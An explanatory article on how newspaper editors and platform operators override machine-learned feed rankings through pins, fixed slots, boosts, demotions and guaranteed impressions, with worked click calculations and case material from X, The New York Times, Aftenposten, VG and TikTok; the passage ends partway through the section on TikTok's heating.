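# Human override of learned ranking in algorithmic feeds

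## How a learned feed ranks items and what counts as overriding it

A feed is a list of articles, posts or videos that a website or app assembles for each visitor, usually longer than anyone reads to the end. In many feeds, a machine-learning model determines the order. The model learns from records of what people clicked, watched, shared or hid, and gives each item a ranking score for each user. Software then sorts the feed by that score. Human override of learned ranking means changing the result through a decision made outside the model. A newspaper editor may keep a story at the top of the home page regardless of its score. A social media company may move down posts from accounts that a user does not follow, or exclude some political posts from its recommendations to comply with an election law.

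The people who override a feed's learned ranking are either editors or operators. Editors select or place items by journalistic or curatorial judgement. Operators, the company or staff who run the feed, may step in for commercial, political or legal reasons. What either can change depends on how the feed works.

### From candidate pool to finished list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review whose authors include practitioners from large platforms, reports that most commercial feeds follow similar principles. Software first gathers a candidate pool, the set of items eligible for scoring and display. A model then scores the candidates for the specific user, and a last step adjusts the sorted list before the user sees it.

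The New York Times has given an unusually full account of how this works at a newspaper in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), where its recommendations team calls the steps pooling, ranking and finishing. The Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 of them on its home page at any one time. Editors traditionally chose and placed these by hand, several times a day. By October 2024, algorithms helped fill nearly half the page. The page is divided into modules, each with its own slots (positions), and the algorithms order stories within a module rather than across the whole page.

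Pooling determines which stories a module can show. Editors either pick them by hand or use a query that collects stories matching the newsroom's rules. A pool typically holds more stories than the module has slots, so the next step ranks them, and the Times often uses a contextual bandit to do this. A bandit is a learning method that tries out items, records which ones get clicks, and favors those that do well. The simplest bandits give every reader the same list, while contextual ones adjust it using facts about the reader, such as reading history or location. The Times can also include a measure of editorial importance in the ranking. The finishing step applies rules that the team developed with the newsroom. Filters lower stories that a reader has already opened or has seen a certain number of times, and an editor can pin a story at the top until someone releases it.

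People take part in all of these steps, yet even the newsroom found the results hard to follow. Reporters had read their own stories, so the already-read filter hid them, and the reporters could not tell whether their work was on the home page. The Times built a browser extension that shows editors which stories each module has selected and which others it could choose from.

Social platforms have the same sequence on a larger scale. Twitter described it in 2023, when the company published part of its code: a service named Home Mixer fetched candidates, ranked them with a model and then applied heuristics and filters, among them one that dropped posts from accounts the user had blocked, as NBC New York reported. In August 2026 the company, by then X, released a much fuller version with the working numbers in it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link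 is worth 40 times a like"), went through its contents. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, while two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, search beyond them. For each post that survives this first cut, Phoenix predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, block its author, report it, and so on. The ranking score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

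score(user, post) = Σ weight(action) × probability(action | user, post)

X's weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while pressing "not interested" has a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. If a user has a 4 per cent chance of liking a post, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a one in 50,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.02, the reply adds 0.05 and the report subtracts a little under 0.005, for a score of about 0.065. Some readers of the code thought a single report cancelled 468 likes, so X's engineers added a note the next day explaining how the weights are used and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like.

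X then adjusts the ranking. Repeated posts by one author lose part of their score, posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of theirs, and another component reorders the list so that neighbouring posts differ. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the code and so a weaker source than the code itself, reports that X starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring, and sends the user 35, because it holds some spare for checks that come after the ranking.

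The published weights go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted of the 2023 release that platforms change such weights frequently. The 2026 release is also incomplete. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying spammers would exploit them.

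### Engagement, satisfaction and the measurable stand-in

Nearly everything in X's formula is an engagement signal, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes or shares. Practitioners call ranking by the probability of these reactions "optimising for engagement". A satisfaction signal is evidence of whether users valued what they saw, usually survey answers or explicit feedback. Working systems mix the two. For example, one of the terms X's formula adds up is the predicted chance that a user will press "not interested", which is explicit feedback.

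Engagement and value can differ because people engage with items for many reasons. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) lists some of them: a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Engagement is still evidence of value, but some kinds are better evidence than others, such as a like compared with a click. Ideally, an operator would have the model maximise value itself and use engagement only as evidence of it. But value does not appear in any log, and Milli and colleagues describe writing down such an objective directly as a non-trivial problem.

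A model also needs many examples with a known outcome, which favours behaviour over opinion. Every visit to a feed produces clicks and pauses. "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it," Ziv Epstein said in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Survey answers are scarce, since most users never see a questionnaire and many who do ignore it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that questionnaires represent satisfaction more accurately, while behavioural data are more plentiful and easier to collect. Practitioners seem to agree. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. It describes much unrealised potential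 in signals other than engagement, and lists the quantity and quality of data among the obstacles to using them at scale.

Satisfaction signals are proxies too. To rank by satisfaction, an operator has to train a model to predict how each user would have answered a survey they never took, and even a real answer records only what someone was willing to say at one moment. The operator has to choose between plentiful engagement data, which may not reflect what users value, and scarce survey answers, which probably come closer.

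Epstein and his colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts in each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user has chosen, with those in the ranked "For You" feed. Posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to gain prominence in "For You" than posts that matched them. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished news that draws engagement from news they thought an ideal feed should put first. These findings give editors and operators a reason to intervene, but they do not show that any particular intervention brings a feed closer to what its users value.

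### A five-slot example

A small example with invented numbers can show exactly what an override does. The feed has five slots, and the probability that a user looks at a given slot, called its examination probability, falls down the page. The candidate pool holds five items, A to E. The model ranks them by its estimate of the probability that the user will click on each item if they look at it, and these estimates are correct.

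| Slot | Examination probability | Item | Click probability if examined | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | A | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.6 | B | 0.08 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.4 | C | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.3 | D | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.2 | E | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Total | | | | 0.195 |

The last column is the product of the two probabilities. Its total, 0.195, is the expected number of clicks per visit, or roughly one click in every five visits. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that an item's appeal does not depend on its slot or its neighbours, which is only approximately true in real feeds. Position clearly affects clicks. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, cites a test on the news site swissinfo.ch in which where a recommendation box appeared on the page could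 substantially change how often people clicked in it.

Sorting by click probability gives the highest possible total. If A and B are swapped, slot 1 yields 0.08 and slot 2 yields 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the total falls from 0.195 to 0.187 clicks per visit. The loss of 0.008 is the difference between the two slots' examination probabilities times the difference between the two items' click probabilities, (1.0 − 0.6) × (0.10 − 0.08). By the same formula, any swap that moves a weaker item above a stronger one lowers the total, so no other order can do better. The complete reversal, with E at the top and A at the bottom, gives the lowest total, 0.138. Rearranging these five items can therefore reduce clicks by at most 0.057 per visit, or 29 per cent. Bringing in a sixth item that hardly anyone would click could reduce them by more.

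Displacement is the difference between the list a user gets and the list the model would have shown. Swapping A and B moves two items by one slot each, and one effect of this displacement is a loss of about 4 per cent of clicks. An editor might think the swap is well worth the lost clicks, but we can't tell from the table whether that is right, because it has no column for value.

Click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, depends on how the feed's software logs impressions. An impression is one showing of an item to one user. If the software logs one whenever it loads the page, item B in slot 2 gets a click-through rate of 4.8 per cent, although 8 per cent of the people who look at it click. Aftenposten's system logs an impression only when the article appears on screen. This reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, because people scroll past articles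 without looking at them.

### The definition of an override

"Override" has more than one use, so a comparison across publishers and platforms needs a single meaning. The Times team applies it to pinning, where an editor sets aside the algorithm's output. Holzleitner and colleagues write that at Aftenposten, journalists and data scientists jointly define the rules for placing articles, and the editorial team can override those rules.

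A decision counts as an override if someone acting for the publisher or platform makes it, the learned score does not determine it, and it can make the feed's items or their order differ from what the model would have shown.

Pinning a story clearly counts as an override. So does a standing rule, a condition that someone writes in advance and software applies to every list, such as a maximum age for articles, because a person chose the rule and the feed would look different without it. Engineers tend to call these business rules and do not think of them as interventions, since nobody changes the feed by hand on the day. In a May 2026 description of its code, X announced that "we have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The August release nevertheless contains several fixed multipliers that adjust the finished score. The word "most" allows for these standing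 rules, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that a model runs the feed alone.

Choosing the objective is also a human decision, and often a more consequential one. When X's staff gave a copied link forty times the weight of a like, they affected every list on the platform. They did not override the score, though, because without weights there is no score, and so no list that the model would otherwise have shown. The three-quarters multiplier on posts from strangers does override the score, because removing it leaves a complete ranking with those posts higher up.

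The boundary between the objective and an override is not sharp. X could have multiplied every weight by 0.75 for posts from strangers and obtained the same score from inside the formula. On the reading in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X has done something similar elsewhere, giving replies a weight of 20 instead of the usual 5 on original posts when the user and the author follow each other. The bonus depends on the predicted chance of a reply, so a friend's post that the user will probably not answer gains little. It sets the value of a reply between friends more than it directs the feed to show friends' posts, so on balance it belongs with the objective. A reasonable person could still call it a boost, an upward change to an item's score. Two companies with identical policies might disclose different numbers of overrides because one put its adjustments inside the sum.

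Paid advertising does not count as an override, because an advertisement holds its place through payment. X's code treats advertisements as a separate source, and inserting one moves everything below it down a slot without changing the order of the other posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a component that sorts ranked posts by whether they are safe for brands, then rearranges them so that advertisements appear only beside safe ones. This rearrangement is a commercially motivated override, because the posts it moves have no sponsor and the rule for moving them comes from people at X.

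Users can also change their own feeds, but this does not count as an override, because the definition covers only changes made by someone acting for the publisher or platform. X, for example, removes posts from accounts a user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted, before ranking the rest. The effect of users' choices can be very large. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured their feeds according to the values they wanted to see there, and the resulting order had no correlation with that of the engagement feed.

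Random exploration deliberately departs from the score. A bandit algorithm that showed only the items with the best results so far would never collect enough data to tell whether a new item does better, so it gives some slots to items with little data. The list then differs from a strict ranking, but chance picked those items, not a person. Actual systems tend to combine exploration with human choices about who should benefit. X's code can lift a post towards the fifteenth or sixteenth slot if it has had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Gathering data on unknown posts is exploration, but reserving the lift for small accounts is a policy, so that part is a standing rule like any other.

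When an operator deletes a post from the whole platform, nothing is left to rank, so the deletion is a matter of content moderation. Many other measures leave the post up. Antipov describes safety labels on X that keep a post visible to its author's followers but exclude it from recommendations to everyone else. The post still exists and the model could still score it, so withholding it from non-followers' feeds meets both tests. The author will find the change hard to notice because the regular audience keeps reacting while new readers stop arriving.

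### Hard cases

Suppose an editor pins item A in the example feed, where the model already has it in first place. The user sees the same five items in the same order, expected clicks stay at 0.195, and displacement is zero. The pin is still an override because A now stays at the top whatever happens to its score. If interest in the story fades by evening and its click probability drops to 0.07, the model would put B first, for 0.169 expected clicks, but the pin keeps A first, for 0.165. In a personalised feed, a pin can change some readers' lists immediately. The Times shows a pinned story to all readers until an editor unpins it, and the story that ranks first for one reader may rank fourth for another. The editor's log will contain one pin, but a comparison of lists will find no change for some readers and a considerable change for others. A published override rate is therefore hard to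 interpret unless the publisher states whether it counts decisions taken or lists changed.

The opposite case is a model that makes intervention unnecessary. Suppose an operator trains a model on years of home pages that editors laid out by hand, with the editors' placements as the target instead of clicks, and it produces exactly the page the editors would have made. The editors review it and change nothing. The page contains no override, because no one decided anything outside the score. It still reflects the editors' judgement as fully as a page they built themselves, because the model was trained to reproduce their placements. A low count of overrides therefore cannot show that clicks govern a feed. The count may even fall from year to year while readers see the same kind of page, because the model gets better at anticipating corrections that editors used to make. Similarly, a feed's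 resemblance to an editor's taste does not prove that an editor intervened.

The Times uses a method partway between imitation and intervention. It treats a story as more important the longer the story held a prominent position on the home page. Someone chose that position for that particular story, but without considering the module now being ranked.

Direct ratings are harder to classify. Editors at the Times may assign a rank to each story in a pool, and journalists at Aftenposten give each article an "initial news value" when they publish it. The rating then becomes part of the score that software uses to sort the feed, so it can look like part of what the model learned. Whether it counts as an override depends on how its weight is set. If training sets the weight, the rating is one input among many, and it raises a story only as far as readers' past behaviour supports the journalists'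 judgment. If people set the weight by hand, as Aftenposten's team did for the components of its score, the rating is an override even when no one moves anything on the page, because the story rises on a journalist's judgment that it is important.

Counting ratings, however, does not show how often journalists override the ranking, because a rating may leave the order unchanged. Suppose a rating in the example feed adds a fixed amount to an item's click probability before the sort. An extra 0.01 for B brings it to 0.09, still behind A, so the list does not change. An extra 0.03 for E brings it to 0.07, which moves it past C and D into the third slot and lowers expected clicks from 0.195 to 0.192. At a newspaper where every article gets a rating on publication, counting ratings would imply that journalists override the ranking of every article. Measuring the effect of the ratings requires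 sorting the same pool with and without them and comparing the two lists.

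## Fixed slots and pinned items

Fixed slots and pinned items take positions out of the ranking, so an article's score cannot change what readers see there. A journalist's rating, by contrast, only feeds into the score. A fixed slot is a position that the publisher reserves for items chosen by people. A pinned item is a story that someone has locked into a position until they release it or it expires. A newsroom can reserve the same three slots for its editors all year and change the stories every hour, or it can reserve none and pin one story for an afternoon while the model fills the other positions.

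### How software fills the list

The software first puts the editors' stories in the reserved slots. It then removes those stories from the model's ranked list, so that none appears twice, and fills the remaining slots from that list in order of score. When a reservation ends, the software fills that slot from the ranked list again.

In the five-slot example feed, suppose an editor pins a new story, P, to slot 1 and item C to slot 2. The software removes C from the model's list, leaving A, B, D and E, and fills slots 3 to 5 with A, B and D. E drops out of the feed, and readers see P, C, A, B, D. If the software had left C in the model's list, C would have appeared again in slot 5.

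Arc XP's *Filtering and Editorial Signals*, the documentation for a publishing system, describes a different way to produce the same list. The software drops items that editors have excluded, adjusts and sorts the scores, moves pinned items into position and cuts the list to length. It places the pins from the top down because if it put C in slot 2 before putting P in slot 1, P would push C down to slot 3. It also fetches more candidates than the page needs, so that exclusions and pins do not leave gaps at the end.

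An editor pins a story by clicking a button in a curation tool, which sends the system the story, its position and, optionally, a start and an end time. The pin takes effect the next time a reader's page loads recommendations, without retraining the model. An editor can set a live blog's pin to end with the event. A pin without an end time stays until someone deletes it.

Pinning a story does not always guarantee that readers will see it. Arc XP promises that a story an editor pins to slot 1 will open every reader's list, but notes on the same page that the software skips the pin if the story is not among the candidates for that reader's request. Algolia's *Rule matching algorithm* describes search software that, by contrast, inserts a pinned item even if it does not match the user's search.

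Algolia's software also removes a pinned item from its original position when that position was higher, so a pin can lower an item. If an editor pins A to slot 3 of the example feed, readers who would have seen it first now see it third.

### Conflicts, empty slots and stories already read

Two editors may pin different stories to the same slot, and software companies handle this conflict differently. In Algolia's system, the item whose identifier comes first alphabetically gets the slot, and the other moves down to the next free one. Readers still get both items, but their order doesn't depend on news value. According to Coveo's *Pin rules for slots*, written for online shops, the system gives the slot to the most recent pin and ignores the older one. This would suit breaking news better, since the latest decision probably reflects the latest facts, but the first editor's story would lose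 its place even though nobody had decided to remove it. Coveo tells its customers to avoid creating such conflicts.

A reserved slot may also have nothing to show, because the editors have not chosen a story or someone has withdrawn it. The usual solution is to let the model fill the slot. Piano's *How to show editorial content in the recommendations widget* explains how a publisher can assign slots to a collection of articles that editors tag in their ordinary publishing system. When the collection is empty, those slots show personalised recommendations, so the publisher can set them up before any story is ready.

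If an editor pins three related stories to slots 1 to 3 and the second becomes unavailable, filling the gap from the model's list would put the model's best item between the other two, splitting a group the editor meant to keep together. Algolia's *Keep pinned items together with pin blocks* describes a setting, on by default for new sets of pins, that instead moves the third story up to slot 2 and fills slot 3 from the model's list.

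It is harder to decide whether to show a pinned story to readers who have already opened it. Piano's instructions reserve the editors' choice for people who have not yet read it. The New York Times team wrote in Nieman Lab that a pinned story goes to all readers, which, taken literally, includes those who have already read it. Showing it to them again makes sense for a developing story, which may have been updated since, but much less for a long feature that will not change.

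### What four newspapers reserve

The Globe and Mail, a Canadian national newspaper, runs nearly all of its website with software called Sophi, which reviews every page every ten minutes. *Sophi Automation*, the newspaper's undated entry for the Online Journalism Awards, states that editors still curate the top three story packages on the home page and the business page, and can override Sophi's decisions elsewhere. Gartry's *Personalised news*, a Reuters Institute article written in 2024 or later, also reports that editors always choose the stories in the top three slots on the home page.

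The front page of Aftenposten, the Norwegian newspaper whose placement rules editors can override, is one long scrolling feed. Holzleitner and colleagues describe its layout around the time of a test that ran from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024. Editors placed the first four articles by hand, and three or four more at varying positions, to make sure the page met the newspaper's journalistic mission. The first four positions were fixed slots, while the other hand-placed articles were more like pins, since editors chose the position as well as the story.

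*Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, studied a month of data from June 2023 at VG, another Norwegian newspaper. It reports that the first three rows of the front page were typically reserved for free "hard" news about the most important current events. VG's algorithm could choose only from paywalled "soft" news, such as sport, entertainment and lifestyle, so it could not fill those rows. Editors also assembled most of the page below them. The algorithm could not pick an article that an editor had already chosen, which prevented duplicates.

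According to its team's October 2024 description of the page, The New York Times let editors pin a story to the top of a module ordered by an algorithm. The story stayed there for every reader until an editor removed it. The Times did not reserve a set number of slots for pins. Some of these modules were prominent, but a pinned story was not necessarily at the top of the page. Editors placed many other stories by hand, without needing to pin them.

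These arrangements are hard to compare by counting. A package or a row can hold several stories, so three packages at the Globe and Mail may take up more of the screen than four articles at Aftenposten.

### What a pin costs in clicks

The example feed can show how much a pin reduces expected clicks. Story P comes from the editors' list, and a user who looks at it has a 0.03 probability of clicking, lower than for any item the model chose, so the model would have left it out. The table shows the effect of pinning P to each slot in turn and moving everything below it down by one.

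| Slot of P | List shown | Expected clicks per visit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pin | A, B, C, D, E | 0.195 | |
| 1 | P, A, B, C, D | 0.150 | 23% |
| 2 | A, P, B, C, D | 0.178 | 9% |
| 3 | A, B, P, C, D | 0.188 | 4% |
| 4 | A, B, C, P, D | 0.191 | 2% |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, P | 0.193 | 1% |

In slot 1, which everyone looks at, P earns 0.03 clicks where A used to earn 0.10, a loss of 0.07. The slots below gain a total of 0.025, because A earns more in slot 2 than B did there, B earns more in slot 3 than C did, and so on. This leaves a net loss of 0.045 clicks per visit. Placing P in slot 4 instead gives a net loss of only 0.004, mostly because fewer people look that far and partly because P displaces weaker items.

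The loss of clicks also depends on which story is pinned, and pinning A to slot 1 would cause no loss. Editors often choose stories that appeal to a wide audience, as Klimashevskaia and colleagues found in VG's paywalled articles, so P is closer to the worst case than to a typical pinned story. But a newspaper that reserves several slots can lose more clicks than the table shows. Two stories as weak as P in slots 1 and 2 would reduce expected clicks to 0.124, a loss of 36 per cent.

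The calculation covers one visit and counts only clicks. If readers come back more often because they trust the page to show them what matters, the pin may make up for the clicks it loses. Visits would have to rise by 30 per cent for this to happen with P in slot 1, but by only about 2 per cent with P in slot 4. Readers could also give up on a page that keeps showing them the same dull story. The example fixes the examination probabilities, although in practice a dull first item might make people stop scrolling. For a story published five minutes ago, a click probability of 0.03 is little more than a guess.

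The arithmetic also leaves out the value of being informed. People can learn from a headline without clicking, and an editor may think it important that they do. Suppose the editor values each look at P's headline as much as some fraction of a click. Moving P above another item is then worthwhile if that fraction is larger than the difference between the two items' click probabilities. P deserves a place above E if a look is worth more than 0.01 clicks, and above A only if it is worth more than 0.07. The editor has to judge what a look is worth, but pinning P to slot 1 makes sense only if fourteen or fifteen people seeing the headline matter at least as much as one click.

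Measurements of this drawback are hard to find. Holzleitner and colleagues excluded articles placed by editors from their analysis, and the VG study excluded the free news that filled the top rows, so neither shows what readers would have clicked if the model had controlled the top of the page. Aftenposten also has not directly measured how its personalised ranking affects subscription cancellations, which are closer to the long-term effect that matters here.

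Some evidence comes from reader comments, which newspapers also pin. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) examined discussions of several hundred comments in which journalists typically pinned between one and five. The pins had almost no effect on the sorted discussion as a whole, but the effect was more noticeable among the first ten comments, which had more varied vocabulary, higher readability scores and a closer connection to the article's topic. The study measured the text rather than readers' behaviour, and its findings may not apply to news stories. Still, it suggests that studies of pinning should measure its effect on the part of the list people actually see.

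### Why publishers keep the top

The most common reason for fixing slots or pinning items is to give readers some news in common. The New York Times says in *Personalization*, a help page last updated in December 2023, that it personalises parts of its site but that its mission is to offer "a shared news judgment for the most important news of the day". Holzleitner and colleagues write that without editorial rules, recommendations could become so individual that readers lose a "shared reality".

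This is a good argument against personalising the top of the page, but it does not show that an editor should choose the stories. A list of the most-read stories would also be the same for everyone. Before its test, Aftenposten ranked articles by recency, popularity and click-through rate without any personalisation, and it still kept the first four positions for editors. To justify reserving positions for editors, a publisher must also claim that they can recognise importance that clicks do not reveal. The Globe and Mail relies on a claim like this. Gartry explains its three reserved slots by the newspaper's role in setting the national agenda, which it could hardly perform by following readers' clicks.

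People who build news recommendation systems tend to accept that editors can override them. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers and product staff at nine news organisations. One said their company differed from YouTube, Instagram and TikTok because its editors decide at any time what the public most needs to know. Another's reason for keeping control from readers was that the publisher may want to push a story, for journalistic or other reasons. A third worked for an organisation that had removed personalised recommendations after six months so that everyone would see the same thing, as in a printed newspaper.

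Caution is another reason to reserve the top slots for editors, since a bad choice does the most damage where everyone looks. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that VG kept the top for editors because it might need "a more cautious human touch". Better algorithms could weaken this reason over time, but they may not remove the demand for pins. Swedish Radio built news values such as on-location reporting and new perspectives into its algorithm, and its newsrooms received it well. But Gartry found that some digital staff saw it as a "straitjacket" and worked around it by pinning top stories or changing publication times.

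Some publishing executives expect home pages to rely more on personalisation and less on editorial curation. In Digiday's *Bold Call*, from early 2026, Forbes's chief innovation officer, Nina Gould, said the days of fully curated home pages were over, and the Washington Post's chief product officer, Mike Dyer, expected editorial judgement to become a filter on personalisation rather than the organising principle. Both forecasts leave room for a few reserved slots above a personalised page, and the executives interviewed still expected the home page to carry a curated selection of the day's most important news.

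The main objection to pins is that they ignore differences between readers. The Times team itself called pinning "rather blunt" in Nieman Lab. Suppose P's click probability of 0.03 is an average over two groups. A quarter of readers follow the subject and would click with probability 0.12 if they looked, and the rest would never click. With P pinned to slot 1, the average is still 0.150 clicks per visit. A personalised model would put P first for the interested quarter and leave it out for everyone else, which raises the average to 0.206. Compared with that model, the pin reduces clicks by 27 per cent, entirely among readers who do not want the story.

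But the pin only changes anything for those readers, since the others would have seen P first anyway. Reaching people who would not have looked for the story is the purpose of the pin when the story is a change to the voting rules, but a pinned match report mostly gets in their way. So the objection is weak for news that everyone needs and strong for almost everything else. It also gets stronger during the day, as more of the people who wanted the story have already read it. An end time, or a rule that skips people who have read the story, solves part of the problem. The Times's editors wanted a gentler option, and its team built a tool that starts a story at the top and then gradually returns it to the algorithm.

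## Injected items, boosts and demotions

A pin gives every reader the same story in the same slot. Editors and operators also have tools that leave more of the decision to the model. They can inject an item the model did not retrieve, or they can raise an item's score, guarantee it a number of impressions, demote it, or exclude it. They often need to combine these tools, because a boost does nothing for an item that never entered the candidate pool.

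### Injecting an item

An item can miss the candidate pool because it is too new to have any clicks, because its author has few followers, or because the user has never shown interest in its subject. The model doesn't score such an item, so a boost has no score to multiply, and someone has to add the item to the feed.

If an editor adds a story to the pool before ranking, the model scores it like any other candidate, so only readers more interested in it than average will see it. Adding the story to the finished list instead guarantees that readers get it, as a pin would. The story then also skips any earlier checks, such as one that removes posts from blocked accounts, unless engineers repeat them at the end.

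Social platforms have injected information they chose themselves at the top of feeds. Gizmodo's *Behind the Scenes, TikTok Employees Are Pulling the Strings of Virality* gives information about elections and Covid-19 as examples, and notes that Instagram labelled its election posts with an explanation.

### Multiplying and adding

A boost changes the score the model has given an item before the software sorts the list. The software either multiplies the score by a factor or adds a fixed amount to it.

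P scores 0.03 and A scores 0.10, so P needs a factor above 3.33 to overtake A. A factor of 2.2 raises P to 0.066, which puts it third, between B and C. For a reader whose click probability for P is 0.05, the same factor raises P to 0.11 and puts it first. The table compares this factor with adding 0.045 and with pinning P to slot 1, for readers who differ only in their interest in P.

| Reader's click probability for P | Slot with no override | Slot with factor of 2.2 | Slot with 0.045 added | Slot with pin to slot 1 |
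|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 5 | 1 |
| 0.03 | None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4 or 5 (tied with D) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the pin, both boosts keep some personalisation. The factor raises P's score most where the model already predicts some interest, and it can never get P shown to someone for whom that score is zero. The addition raises P's score by the same amount for everyone, so P reaches the last slot even for a reader who would not click.

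The choice between them therefore depends on which readers the editor wants to reach. Suppose again that a quarter of readers would click on P with probability 0.12 and the rest never would. Multiplying by 2.2 changes nobody's list, because the interested quarter already see P first and the others' scores stay at zero. An editor who wants to reach the uninterested readers needs an addition, a guarantee or a pin.

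A factor can also reduce clicks more among fairly interested readers than among average ones. For the reader at 0.03, the boost puts P in third place and reduces expected clicks by 4 per cent, as a pin to that slot would. For the reader at 0.05, it reduces expected clicks from 0.197 to 0.170, or 14 per cent, because it moves P above three items that this reader likes better.

If engineers retrain the model and all its scores come out half as large, multiplying by a factor still produces the same order, but adding 0.045 now lifts P from 0.015 to 0.060, above A's new score of 0.050. Multiplying has the wrong effect on negative scores, which a formula like X's can produce when the predicted chance of a report or a block outweighs everything else. Multiplying −0.04 by 2 to boost a post lowers its score to −0.08, and multiplying by 0.75 to demote it raises its score to −0.03. A system with negative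 scores needs a separate rule for them.

### A boost that fades

A boost can also change an item's slot directly. The New York Times does this with "exposure boosting", a gentler alternative to pinning. Editors decide in advance how fast a story moves down from the top of its module before the bandit takes over again, the Times team wrote in Nieman Lab.

Suppose P starts in slot 1 of the example feed and drops one slot each hour, with the same number of visits every hour. Over five hours, expected clicks average 0.180 per visit, compared with 0.150 if P had stayed in slot 1. Readers look at P half as often as they would if it stayed pinned, but the publisher loses only a third as many clicks. Sixty per cent of that loss falls in the first hour. An editor who mainly wants people to notice a story, and does not need it to lead the page, gets more looks per lost click by moving it down each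 hour than by keeping it pinned.

The drawback of a schedule of slots is that the editor has to estimate, when setting the boost, how long the story will matter. The story then moves down at the scheduled times, even if it becomes more important during the afternoon, unless someone intervenes. If the boost multiplies the story's score instead, the story climbs when its predicted clicks rise.

### Guaranteed impressions and pacing

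A guarantee specifies how much exposure an item should get but not its position. Someone sets a target, such as 5,000 impressions in ten hours, and the software compares the impressions delivered so far with the number due by then at regular intervals. It raises the item's priority if delivery is behind and lowers it if delivery is ahead. Engineers call this adjustment pacing, and advertising systems use it too. The boost ends when the item reaches the target.

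Suppose 1,000 readers visit the example feed each hour, and the software logs an impression only when a reader looks at the slot. P has a target of 5,000 impressions in ten hours, or 500 an hour. With a factor of 2.2 it sits in slot 3, where 40 per cent of visitors look, so it gets 400 an hour. After four hours it has 1,600 impressions instead of 2,000. It now needs about 567 an hour, more than slot 3 can supply. The software raises the factor to 2.7, which gives P a score of 0.081, just above B's 0.08. P moves up to slot 2, where it gets 600 impressions an hour and reaches the target 20 minutes before the deadline. The guarantee has reduced the feed's clicks over that time by about 124, from the 1,950 it would otherwise have earned.

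The software needs to check P's impression count often. If it waited nine hours before its first adjustment, P would need 1,400 impressions in the last hour, and the feed has only 1,000 visitors an hour. The schedule should also follow the site's usual traffic, or the software will treat every quiet night as a shortfall and boost the item more than necessary.

With pacing, the less reader interest the model predicts for an item, the larger the boost the item needs to reach its target. An operator can cap the boost to protect the rest of the feed, but the item may then miss its target.

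The meaning of a target also depends on how the software counts impressions. If it logs one whenever the page loads, P can sit in slot 5 and collect 1,000 impressions an hour while the feed loses only two clicks an hour. P then reaches its target of 5,000 in half the time allowed, but readers have looked at it only about 1,000 times, and most of the audience has never seen the headline.

### The Times's exposure minimums

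The Times guarantees every story in a module a minimum number of impressions on the home page before the algorithm takes over. The team introduced these "exposure minimums" because editors feared that an algorithm alone would give some stories, particularly less popular ones, too little exposure.

The Times team said in Nieman Lab that higher minimums usually give stories more exposure but can interfere with the algorithm's optimisation and reduce overall engagement. The team sets the minimum with the newsroom and through A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of readers. The article doesn't give the minimum or the size of the loss, so outsiders cannot tell how much engagement the Times gives up.

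Some of those impressions would be useful even to a team that cared only about clicks, because a bandit has to show a new story to estimate its click probability. After 100 impressions of a story with a true click probability of 0.03, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.017, so the story could easily appear twice as popular as it is. After 1,000 impressions the standard error is about 0.005, and the story is clearly weaker than C. Up to roughly that point, a minimum provides information the bandit needs to rank the story. Beyond it, the newsroom gains only exposure for the story.

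According to the team, the guaranteed minimums also made the newsroom willing to accept algorithms in prominent sections, including the features module at the top right of the home page, whose contents are among the most widely read on the page. The Times made that arrangement permanent in the spring of 2024. Editors' daily updates to the module fell by a third and overall engagement rose. The rise doesn't contradict the team's warning about minimums, because it reflects the whole change from manual to algorithmic programming, and the same algorithm with lower minimums might have raised engagement more.

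### TikTok's heating

TikTok has guaranteed exposure to individual videos that its staff picked by hand, a practice it calls heating. Forbes reported on it in January 2023, based on internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button* quotes a definition from that report, "boosting videos into the For You feed through operation intervention" to reach a certain number of views. The For You feed is TikTok's main stream of recommended videos.

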